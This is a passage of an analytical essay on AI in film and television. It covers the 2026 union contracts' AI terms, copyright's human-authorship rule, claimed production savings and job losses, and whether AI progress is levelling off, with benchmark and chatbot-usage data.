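TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks* reports that negotiations on this point stalled quickly. Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI had just collapsed, and the AMPTP cited it as an example of how far the studios were from earning regular income by licensing their work to AI companies. The lack of regular income is a reason not to set a rate, but a weaker reason to refuse to promise writers a share, which would have cost the studios nothing if they earned no licensing income.

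Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that he doesn't expect another major licensing deal until the studios are sure of the law. The unsettled question is whether training AI on creative work is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. To influence the answer, WGAW joined two briefs in October 2026 supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

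The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the AI language in the guild's summary "fairly light". The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the Writers Guild of America sellout contract!* (2026), which urged members to vote no. It objected that individual writers can't opt out when studios license their work for AI training, that studios can still use AI for outlines and concepts, and that the disclosure rules are weak.

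The objection about training is correct, and the one about disclosure has some merit. The one about outlines is only partly right, because a studio can't reduce a writer's fee by supplying an AI outline. The site also calls the training licences "union-approved", which overstates the guild's power, since the guild can ask for a meeting about a licence but can't veto it.

The guild's main defence is that it had to rescue its health fund. It expects the deal to bring the fund another $321 million, including $280 million in new money from the companies. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the negotiating committee accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to get those contributions. Joe Henderson, who ran the series *Lucifer*, called the contract "about as good a deal as we could get in the current economy" (Low, 2026, *The WGA Deal's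 'Cruelest Cut'*). That is a reasonable defence of the whole contract, but it implies that the guild used most of its bargaining power on something other than AI.

### The actors' and directors' terms

SAG-AFTRA had a more urgent reason to change its contract, because Tilly Norwood had appeared since the previous one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 90 per cent of votes favoured the four-year agreement that members ratified on 4 June 2026, though only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted.

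Under the new terms, producers agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real performer, whose consent and pay the contract protects, and they must still notify the union and bargain with it. If a producer breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more money than a human actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

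The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios had rejected a simpler idea, the "Tilly Tax", which would have required a producer to pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay could discourage producers.

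He also said producers might justify using a synthetic performer if, for example, a stunt is physically impossible or the character is artificial. Norwood's character in *Misaligned* is an AI, so that film's producers might have a better case than most, if the contract applied to it.

The actors' terms are stronger than the writers' in one important way, because SAG-AFTRA can seek damages if a producer improperly gives a human role to software, while Article 72 provides no remedy if a studio does the same with a writing job. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026) describes a renewed commitment that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". That is a more direct promise than the writers have, since their contract establishes that AI is not a writer but doesn't promise that a person will write every script.

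The actors got almost the same notice clause on AI training as the writers, including the phrase "remuneration, if any". According to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the directors' agreement also requires companies to be open about licensing work to train commercial AI.

### Who owns a script that nobody wrote

US copyright protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by trying to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that a person must create the work "in the first instance". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reason, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme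 Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

Lawyers disagree about how final the rule is. The law firm Knobbe Martens argues that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal in effect applies the rule nationwide, and that any change will probably have to come from Congress. Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the court could still consider the question in a later case, which is correct because declining to hear an appeal doesn't decide the legal question. But the difference matters little to studios at present, since the same federal office registers copyrights for the whole country.

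Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, so his case did not settle how much a person has to contribute. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts is not enough with current tools, because the user doesn't control how the system turns them into a finished work. It had already refused to register a picture that the artist Jason Allen said took at least 624 prompts.

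But people who use AI don't lose the copyright in what they add themselves. If a screenwriter revises an AI draft, copyright can cover the new dialogue and the new arrangement of scenes, but not the AI-written sentences that the writer left unchanged.

A studio that filmed a purely machine-written script could still own a copyright in the film, because people would have directed, acted in and edited it. But the studio would not own the plot, the characters or the dialogue, so a rival could legally copy the dialogue, film the same story or make a sequel. Studios that hope to build a series of films around a character therefore have a good reason to hire a writer.

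Copyright gives studios a reason to hire a person, but on its own it also encourages the arrangement that writers fear. If a writer replaces every line and most of the plot of a bad AI draft, the studio gets a fully protected script, whereas a good draft that needs only a light polish stays mostly unprotected. So a studio that cared only about copyright could order a cheap, bad draft and pay someone a small fee to replace it. Article 72 of the union contract makes that harder by requiring the studio to pay the writer at least the minimum for a first writer.

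Studios own the copyright in most of the scripts they commission, so the human authorship rule protects their property and helps writers only indirectly. This explains why Article 72 lets a company reject a writer's use of AI that could weaken the company's copyright.

The incentive is weaker for low-budget work. A company that makes a microdrama in a few days and earns most of its money within weeks may not care whether someone copies the script next year. A company can also hide its use of AI, because the Copyright Office relies largely on what applicants tell it. The office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial, and an applicant who knowingly gives false information can lose the registration.

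The Oscars give the makers of prestigious films another reason to use human writers. For films released in 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences decided that AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, but asked voters to consider how far a person was behind the creative work. Its rules for the 2027 ceremony require a screenplay to have a human author. These rules matter for films like *Good Will Hunting*, but not for serials made for phones, which don't compete for Oscars.

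### What the contracts leave out

The contracts bind only the companies that have signed them, so they don't cover the film student Paul Schrader imagined. The actors' contract also has a gap for microdramas, even when the company making them has signed it. If a signatory starts making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for performers who negotiate their own deals.

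The guild also has trouble enforcing its AI rules when nobody discloses the use. An executive can get a plot from ChatGPT and describe it to a writer in a meeting, which leaves no text to disclose. A dishonest producer could put a person's name on an AI draft, and detection software might not expose it. WGAW asks members who encounter AI at work to report it. It also advises them to refuse to let a company transcribe a pitch with AI, because the company would get written material without paying for it.

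The biggest gap in these protections is work that studios never commission. The union contract sets a minimum price for a script and, on some series, a minimum number of writers, but it doesn't require studios to order any scripts. Strong rules can even make this worse, because a studio that has to pay the full minimum whenever it gives a writer an AI draft has more reason to look for projects that don't need a writer. Affleck's forecast is therefore much more likely to hold for the work writers are hired to do than for the number of writing jobs.

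The new contracts last four years, which adds to the risk. Screen Daily reports that the studios had pushed for five. The World Socialist Web Site warned that a four-year contract would divide the writers from the actors by putting them on different schedules, but the actors then accepted four years too. Their contract ends on 30 June 2030, two months after the writers'.

August told TheWrap that the guild had agreed to four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three-year ones. Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, his co-chair on the negotiating committee, said that collective action doesn't happen only during contract talks. But AI is changing much faster than television did in the 1960s. Norwood didn't exist when the actors signed their 2023 contract, and they had to bargain over synthetic performers again less than three years later. If an equally unexpected product affects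 writers in 2027, the guild can raise it at the twice-yearly meetings, but the studios won't have to negotiate a new contract until 2030.

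## Cost savings and jobs in film and television

Union contracts can't make a studio order scripts, so writers also depend on how many films and series the studios make. Affleck is optimistic about AI's effect on film work in general. Several productions support his claim that AI will save money on the "expensive and burdensome" parts of film-making, though the figures come from people with a stake in the technology. The decline in employment is harder to reconcile with his optimism about jobs, although AI doesn't appear to be the main cause.

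### What productions say they saved

Netflix's best-known example is the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*. On a July 2025 earnings call, Sarandos said that AI had finished the sequence ten times faster than traditional effects could have (Shibu, 2025, *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*). IBC reports that it was the first final footage from generative AI in any Netflix original, and that the creators made it with Eyeline Studios, a group inside Netflix. Sarandos is the only source for the tenfold figure, and nobody made a version with traditional effects to compare it with.

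If Sarandos is right that the show could not have afforded the sequence without AI, Netflix got a better scene but saved no money, because it would otherwise have spent nothing on the collapse. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* instead reports that Netflix used AI "rather than contract a studio of visual effects artists". On that account, some artists lost a job they would have had. Only someone who has seen the show's budget could say which account is right.

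Even a tenfold gain on one sequence does little to reduce a production's whole budget. Film Stories puts the budget of *The Eternaut* at $15 million. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went on visual effects and AI cut the entire effects bill by 90 per cent, the production would save $1.35 million, or 9 per cent. Affleck said in 2024 that AI should eventually cut production costs by 30 per cent, which would also require savings on sets, travel, crew and shooting days.

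The makers of *House of David*, Amazon's series about the biblical king, have gone further. The first season used 73 AI-generated shots, and TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* reports 350 to 400 AI images in the second. Jon Erwin, who runs the series, said he didn't have the budget to film some of the battles and locations conventionally. He called the cost of augmenting those shots with AI "minuscule" compared with that of traditional effects, but gave no figure.

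The most precise claim about the series comes from a customer case study for Runway, which supplied some of the AI. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes* reports that a scene about Goliath's origins took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. It then says this saved "about five months", which is more than the difference between the two times. The production used traditional effects alongside Runway's tools, so AI did not do all the work on the scene.

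Erwin then directed a prequel in one week with a crew of 100, who never left Los Angeles. The Miami Herald says that such a production would traditionally have taken months and needed several locations. Erwin compared his method to James Cameron's on *Avatar* and Jon Favreau's on *The Mandalorian*. Both productions started before today's generative tools existed, so part of the saving probably comes from filming everything on a soundstage.

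These examples fit Affleck's account of where the savings would come from, since they involve battles, buildings and distant places, not scripts. They are much weaker evidence of how large the savings are, because Netflix, Erwin and Runway all benefit if people believe AI saves a lot. Affleck has been reluctant to say even where *Animals* uses AI, let alone how much it saved.

### Whose work the savings remove

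"Burdensome" is an incomplete description of the work in Affleck's own example, in which 500 people in Singapore draw digital images for two dollars an hour. The work may well be tedious, but software that does it saves money only because the studio stops paying those people.

His numbers also imply that the studio would save little money for each job it cut. If 500 people work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks at two dollars an hour, they earn $2 million in total. Eliminating a year's work for all of them would save the studio that sum, or 2 per cent of the budget of a $100 million film. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the same saving would eliminate a year's work for only 20 people. Affleck gave no source for the two dollars, which seems far too low for a country as rich as Singapore. If the workers earn more, the studio would save more, but all 500 would still lose a year's work.

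If the actors play the North Pole scene near home, the production saves on flights, hotels, fuel and shipping equipment. It also needs the crew for fewer days, and hotels and airlines employ people too, but much of the money saved would not have gone to film workers.

Shorter shoots reduce work even when the crew stays the same size. If a crew of 100 films in one week what would have taken them nine weeks with the older method, Erwin's company would have to film nine such productions to give them as much work. The comparison holds only if somebody would have paid for the nine-week version, and Erwin thinks nobody would have.

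### How many more films it would take

Erwin responds to people who worry about jobs by arguing that high costs stop studios from approving projects. "There's no green lights, there's no jobs," he said in an interview quoted by Chattaway, and he called AI "an antidote to job loss". His argument resembles a familiar one in economics, that when something gets cheaper, people often buy more of it, sometimes enough that producing it employs more workers than before.

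Whether that happens depends on how much more they buy. If each film needs 20 per cent less labour, the industry has to make 25 per cent more films (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) to keep the total amount of work the same. In general, if labour per film falls by a share *s*, output has to rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). A 30 per cent cut requires 43 per cent more films, and a 50 per cent cut requires twice as many. If AI does make a task ten times faster, the industry would need ten times as much of it.

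A studio's budget limits how far output can rise. For example, a studio with $100 million might make ten films a year, each costing $5 million in wages and $5 million in everything else. The table shows what happens if AI makes each film cheaper and the studio spends all the savings on more films.

| What AI saves on each film | Cost per film | Films a year | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | 10 | $50 million |
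| 20% of wages | $9 million | 11.1 | $44.4 million |
| 20% of wages and 20% of other costs | $8 million | 12.5 | $50 million |
| 20% of other costs | $9 million | 11.1 | $55.6 million |

With a fixed budget, total wages fall when the savings come mainly from wages and rise when they come mainly from other costs. Rendering by software belongs in the second row of the table, and the North Pole scene is closer to the last. Fees to AI companies count among the other costs, so they make every outcome worse for workers. The studio could also keep the savings or spend them on improving the same films, which Sarandos has called the bigger business. A studio that attracted new investors or larger audiences could do better than the table suggests.

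Cheaper production would help writers more than effects artists. A film needs a script however its battle scenes are made, so if AI saves only on production, 25 per cent more films should mean roughly 25 per cent more scripts. Effects artists would only have as much work as before. Affleck doesn't expect AI to write the scripts, so on his view, writers have good reason to hope that Erwin is right.

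### Whether studios are making more

There is little sign so far that more films and series are being made. The WGA's *Writer Employment Snapshot*, which covers work made under the guild's contract, counted 198 films released in 2022, 195 in 2023 and 197 in 2024, while television output fell sharply.

| Television season | Series aired | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
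| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

These counts end before *The Eternaut* came out in April 2025, so they are too early to test Erwin's argument. They also exclude work outside the union, including most microdramas and anything people make at home with Seedance. More recently, production in Los Angeles was 3.3 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026).

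The prequel to *House of David* may exist because AI made it affordable. It would be an example of what Erwin describes, but the industry would need many more like it to make up for 134 fewer series in a season.

### Affleck's claim and the employment figures

At Screentime, Affleck said AI was now in use on films that "have the same number of people" and that "in fact, more people technically are being employed". Fore compared this with Labor Department data showing that the American motion picture and video production industry lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21 per cent. By those figures, the industry went from about 233,000 jobs to about 184,000.

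Affleck and the Labor Department can both be right, because he was talking about particular films and it was talking about a whole industry. If every production employed 5 per cent more people but the industry made 25 per cent fewer productions, employment would still fall by about 21 per cent. But Affleck named no film, and the number of people employed on a film is the same whether they work for a week or three months.

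Some AI jobs are new. More than a tenth of Hollywood job advertisements are related to AI, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by Semafor, and Netflix has advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows". But a share of advertisements is a poor measure of growth. If AI accounts for 50 advertisements in 1,000 and the other 950 shrink to 450, its share doubles to 10 per cent even though the number of AI advertisements stays the same.

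The decline continued in mid-2026. The film and sound recording industries lost 3,600 jobs in June, while the American economy as a whole gained 57,000 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*). One month's figure proves little, and this one includes jobs in music recording. The losses in Los Angeles are larger and cover a longer period. Duke University reports that the county has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026.

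Writers have done about as badly. In 2023, the year of the strike, guild members' earnings fell by $603 million, or about 32 per cent, to $1.29 billion, and the number who worked fell by 19.5 per cent to 5,501, according to TheWrap. By 2025, the number of WGA West members reporting any earnings was 27 per cent below its peak three years before, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, which summarises a Deadline report.

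Together, these figures suggest that the number of working writers fell from roughly 6,800 in 2022 to about 5,000 in 2025. Around 70 per cent of that fall came in the strike year. But those jobs didn't come back when the strike ended, and several hundred more disappeared over the following two years.

None of these sources has separate figures for visual effects artists or animators, who do much of the work Affleck expects AI to take over. American data would leave out many of them because they work abroad. For example, the Labor Department would not record any job losses if software replaced all 500 of the workers in Singapore whom Affleck mentions.

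### Other causes of the decline

The decline in writing jobs began before studios could have replaced many people with AI. Meredith Stiehm, the president of the WGA West, told NPR that streaming companies had ordered a glut of new shows until 2022, when Netflix said it had lost subscribers. "Streaming was not profitable for anybody," she said in the interview, which Michigan Public carried. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Stiehm had a reason to say that the trouble started before the strike, since her union had called it, but Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, gave investors much the same explanation. He said the company had "lost a little focus by making too much", according to Iowa Public Radio (2025).

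In its employment report, the WGA attributes job losses to shrinking cable television, cutbacks in streaming series and the studios' refusal to settle the strike sooner, and does not mention AI. The guild had just fought a long strike partly over AI, so it would have had good reason to mention it if members were losing jobs to it.

Productions have also left California. The World Socialist Web Site lists Britain, Canada, Australia, Georgia and New York as places that attract studios with lower costs and bigger subsidies. When a series moves from Los Angeles to Georgia or New York, California loses jobs but the national total stays roughly the same, so the Los Angeles figures exaggerate the national decline. AI might bring some work back. Erwin's crew filmed an epic set in the ancient world without leaving Los Angeles, which presumably took work from crews in the country where it would otherwise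 have been filmed.

Mergers are another cause of job losses, because a combined company needs only one of each department and often orders fewer projects than the two companies did separately. The $110 billion merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery has closed, according to a Deadline headline on NewsNow's *Writers Guild of America News*. The deal came too late to have caused the job losses of 2023 and 2024, but it could lead to more.

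No published study appears to have separated all these causes from the effect of AI, but the guild's television figures allow a rough test. If AI were doing writers' work, studios could make the same number of series with fewer writers on each, whereas simple cutbacks would reduce the number of series and leave about as many writers on each.

Between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons, television lost 1,319 writing jobs. If the remaining 228 series had kept the old average of 8.7 writers, the loss would still have been about 1,160, so the drop in the number of series explains nearly 90 per cent of it. Smaller writing staffs account for the rest. The average fell to 8.0 writers, which was no lower than in 2019–20, when chatbots could not have been the cause.

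Film looks more suspicious on the same test. The number of films released hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but 15 per cent fewer screenwriters worked in the first three quarters of 2024 than in the same period of 2022. Their total earnings fell by only 6 per cent. Fewer writers were sharing the money, and average earnings per working writer rose from about $183,000 to about $202,000 before adjusting for inflation.

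Writers fear that AI will reduce their jobs without reducing the number of films, but cuts to script development are a more ordinary explanation for this pattern. Studios often pay for scripts years before the films come out, and they pay for many scripts that they never film. The films of 2024 therefore mostly reflect earlier spending on scripts, while the number of working screenwriters reflects current spending. A studio that cuts development will employ fewer writers immediately but release fewer films only later. If that is what happened, the number of films should start to fall. If it holds steady for several more years while the number of working writers keeps falling, AI will become a more plausible explanation.

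### Cuts that employers put down to AI

The most direct evidence against Affleck's optimism comes from employers. Fortune reported in 2024 that, in a survey of 300 entertainment industry leaders, three quarters said AI tools had supported "the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs" at their companies.

The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association commissioned the survey, and both represent people whose work AI threatens. The wording is also loose enough that an employer who merged two jobs into one would give the same answer as one who closed a department, and AI can "support" a cut that the company would have made anyway. The survey measured how many leaders had seen such cuts, not how many jobs were lost. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because employers have little to gain by exaggerating. It contradicts Affleck's view that AI leaves crews the same size or larger.

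Employers' public statements are a poor guide to whether AI has eliminated jobs. An executive told the Los Angeles Times that studios "never talk about it in public", referring to their use of AI. A studio that won't admit to using AI is unlikely to announce that it cut a job because of it, so the absence of such announcements doesn't show that jobs are safe.

### Which jobs are most exposed

Visual effects artists look the most exposed. The savings that productions have reported come largely from their work, Affleck warned in 2024 that their companies were in trouble, and they often work in countries where American unions have no influence. Concept artists and animators may be nearly as exposed, judging by who paid for the survey and how closely image generators imitate their work, but there is less evidence about them.

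Location crews also lose work when production moves to a soundstage. A week-long shoot in Los Angeles still needs camera operators, costume makers and electricians, but for fewer days than months on the road, and it needs no local drivers or hotel cooks. IATSE, the union that represents many film crews, said in 2023 that it accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it. That condition is difficult to enforce when AI reduces their work by shortening the shoot.

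Employment fell nationally by 17 per cent among actors and 14 per cent among writers between May 2023 and mid-2025, according to an Otis College report cited by Iowa Public Radio. The synthetic performer Tilly Norwood debuted only at the end of that period, so performers of this kind can hardly explain the actors' losses. Digital crowds are a greater threat to extras. Affleck approves of such crowds, which were replacing extras long before generative AI.

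Writers are in less immediate danger than any of these groups, except perhaps leading actors. No production described here reported saving money on a script, and scripts are a small part of most budgets, so studios will look for savings elsewhere first. Writers have still lost work on the same scale as people whose jobs AI can already do, because their jobs depend on how many shows are made. Between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons, television lost 46 per cent of its lower-level writing jobs and 40 per cent of its upper-level ones. The guild has since counted at least 380 new lower-level positions, some of them on shows that may never air.

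## Whether AI progress is levelling off

Studios have so far looked for savings in effects and locations, not in scripts, but better AI writing could change that. Affleck told Rogan that AI progress was levelling off and supported this with two figures about GPT-5. He also said that most people use AI for companionship, that new technology spreads slowly, and that companies make bold forecasts to justify spending on data centres. He was wrong about progress and, as far as the evidence goes, about companionship, but he was closer to the truth about the pace of adoption and the companies' motives.

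### The GPT-5 figures

A search for Affleck's wording found no earlier source for his claims that GPT-5 was "about 25 percent better" than GPT-4 and used four times as much electricity and data. Siegler corrected the models' names but didn't say where the numbers came from.

The claim that a model is "25 per cent better" is unclear unless it names the test. Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and the next answers 90. The new model gives 12.5 per cent more correct answers but makes half as many mistakes, so the same result can look like a small improvement or a large one. Tests also have a maximum score. If a model already gets 92.5 per cent, no later model can score 25 per cent higher on the same test.

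The size of the improvement between two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its general index. On its coding index, Astra scored 67, two points or about 3 per cent higher than Sol. The gain was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, about eight times Sol's score, and 99.9 per cent, about thirteen times, with one that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning.

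When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it used a different measure, factual accuracy. Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that, with web search on, GPT-5 was 45 per cent less likely to make a factual error than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

Affleck's cost figure is just as vague, because he didn't say whether he meant training the model or running it. The word "data" suggests training, since a finished model needs electricity to answer a question but no new training data. Running costs also depend on whether one measures them per word fragment or per task. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per word fragment for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used a third as many fragments on coding tasks, so the cost per task stayed about the same.

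### Getting better at a higher price

Affleck also argued, more defensibly, that AI will improve but that improving it will be "really expensive". This is a claim about diminishing returns, where each equal gain costs more than the last.

By Affleck's figures, a model 25 per cent better than GPT-4 costs four times as much. If that pattern continues, the next 25 per cent improvement would raise the cost to 16 times that of GPT-4, and the one after that to 64 times, for a model only about twice as good (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). Quality would then level off relative to cost, but it may not level off over time, because developers can spend more each year and computing can get cheaper.

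The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, reports that a correct answer on a test that regularly stumps graduate students once cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall would more than offset four successive fourfold increases. However, companies still pay heavily to reach a new level of performance.

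Returns do diminish sharply when people give the same model more attempts or more time. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. New solutions came more and more slowly, and the total seemed likely to stay below 50 per cent. Together, all the models Epoch had tried had solved 57 per cent, and Epoch guessed that even endless repetition would keep that figure below 70. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that giving a model more time to think typically helps less and less.

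GPT-5's limits applied to the models of 2025, and developers went on to build better ones. Someone who looked only at GPT-5 could still reasonably have concluded that progress was levelling off.

### Test scores since 2025

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that a model has not seen before. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the test's designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 50 math problems that are much harder for people. Even a typical problem in the easier tiers takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

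The table gives scores by leading models of each period.

| Period | ARC-AGI-2 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | 3% (o3) | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| First half of 2026 | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| September to November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

François Chollet and colleagues reported the 3 per cent score for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. ARC Prize published the 37.6 per cent score in December, several weeks before Affleck spoke to Rogan, so scores were already rising steeply when he said AI progress was levelling off.

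The Tier 4 figures come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent on the original. Li Shuiqing (2026) reports 97.6 per cent on a revised version in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* ("GPT-6 Astra has just arrived"). The scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen") that Astra had solved the last problem that no model had managed.

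OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so its models might have learned the answers. Epoch checked this with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't. A model that had learned the answers would be expected to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. With so few problems, though, the difference could be chance.

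Results from an annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, which strictly limits contestants' computing power, are harder to reconcile with the idea that only vast spending brings improvement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 24 per cent in 2025, at 20 cents a puzzle, and 91.25 per cent in 2026. The winning programs are open source and run offline. Their builders could draw on a year of better models and published methods, so others had already paid part of the cost of the improvement.

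### The pace at Anthropic

The independent evaluator METR used to estimate how much human work an AI could do from a single prompt with at least an even chance of success. Mollick notes that the estimate rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026. METR then stopped publishing it because its methods could no longer measure the best models accurately. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that measurement was becoming harder as the models improved.

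A small team from METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing did not explain the speed-up. The team tentatively estimated that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

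The exact speed is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. All of these are above 1, and a levelling off would put the figure below 1. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the full argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Even on that reading, progress was continuing at its old speed.

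General progress in AI did not level off, then, either in the months before the interview or in the ten months after it.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures how well a model writes fiction. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that produces its answer, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong. Developers can train a model on similar problems by letting it try many times and rewarding the correct attempts. This is harder with a screenplay scene, because readers have to judge it and they disagree about what is good.

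That may be why progress has been so uneven. Mollick writes that AI went from "terrible to superhuman" at mathematics problems in 30 months but is "still quite a bad long-form writer". He cites no test of its writing, but he is an AI enthusiast who had just published his second book on the subject, so he had no obvious reason to criticise it unfairly. OpenAI had claimed at the launch of GPT-5 that the model wrote with "literary depth and rhythm", whereas Affleck could not stand to read what such models wrote. Mathematics scores can't settle that disagreement because they don't measure the quality of writing.

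Progress in programming could still help with scripts. A model that can carry out 17 hours of programming has to keep track of many earlier decisions, just as a screenwriter has to remember on page 90 what a character learned on page 12. But a model might keep its plot consistent and still write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, since that habit seems to come from tuning. So Affleck's complaint about AI prose may hold true for longer than his claim that progress has plateaued, but a plateau can't be the reason the complaint holds.

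### What people use chatbots for

Affleck linked the supposed plateau to people's use of AI for companionship. He said many people wanted GPT-4 back when GPT-5 came out because the "vast majority" of users treat AI as a friend to chat with at night. Some users did protest when OpenAI withdrew an older model, but those who protest are a poor sample of all users.

The best evidence comes from Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which used software to sort by topic about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025.

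| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as teaching and how-to advice | 28.3% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% |
| Looking for information | 21.3% |
| Technical help, including programming | 7.5% |
| Images and other media | 6.0% |
| Self-expression, including companionship | 4.3% |
| Other | 4.6% |

The second-to-last row combines relationships and personal reflection (1.9 per cent of messages), games and role play (0.4 per cent), and greetings and small talk (2 per cent). Even if all three count as companionship, they fall far short of a vast majority.

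The study has limits that favour Affleck somewhat. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in its product looking useful rather than addictive. The study excluded users who said they were under 18, and it covered only ChatGPT, not apps made for AI companionship. It also counted messages rather than people, so it can't rule out that many users have an occasional personal chat among hundreds of practical ones. But Affleck's claim was about what most people use AI for, and accounting for these gaps is unlikely to raise the figure from 4 per cent to a majority.

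OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If only 2 per cent of them used ChatGPT mainly for company, that would still be 24 million people, enough to protest loudly about losing a favourite model. Affleck's worry about flattering AI friends could be justified for those people even though his figure is wrong.

Affleck also said this kind of use was unproductive. Writing was one of the largest uses, and in about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Only 1.4 per cent of all messages were requests for fiction. A company that tunes its model for the people who use it most will therefore focus far more on emails than on screenplays.

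### How fast AI is spreading

Affleck's claim that adoption is slow holds up much better for companies than for individuals. One chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, but trying a chatbot takes a minute, while reorganising a company around one can take years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now partly agrees with Affleck. Wright (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* that Altman told a podcast in August 2026 that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that the industry had been "too ambitious on timelines". Altman compared this to the way customers kept going to Blockbuster's video shops out of habit after Netflix began posting DVDs. Affleck had drawn on similar history when he told Rogan that television and streaming encroached on cinema gradually. Wright suspects that Altman's concession is a sales pitch, since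 a slow transition sounds less frightening. But it would be an odd admission if he only wanted to excite investors.

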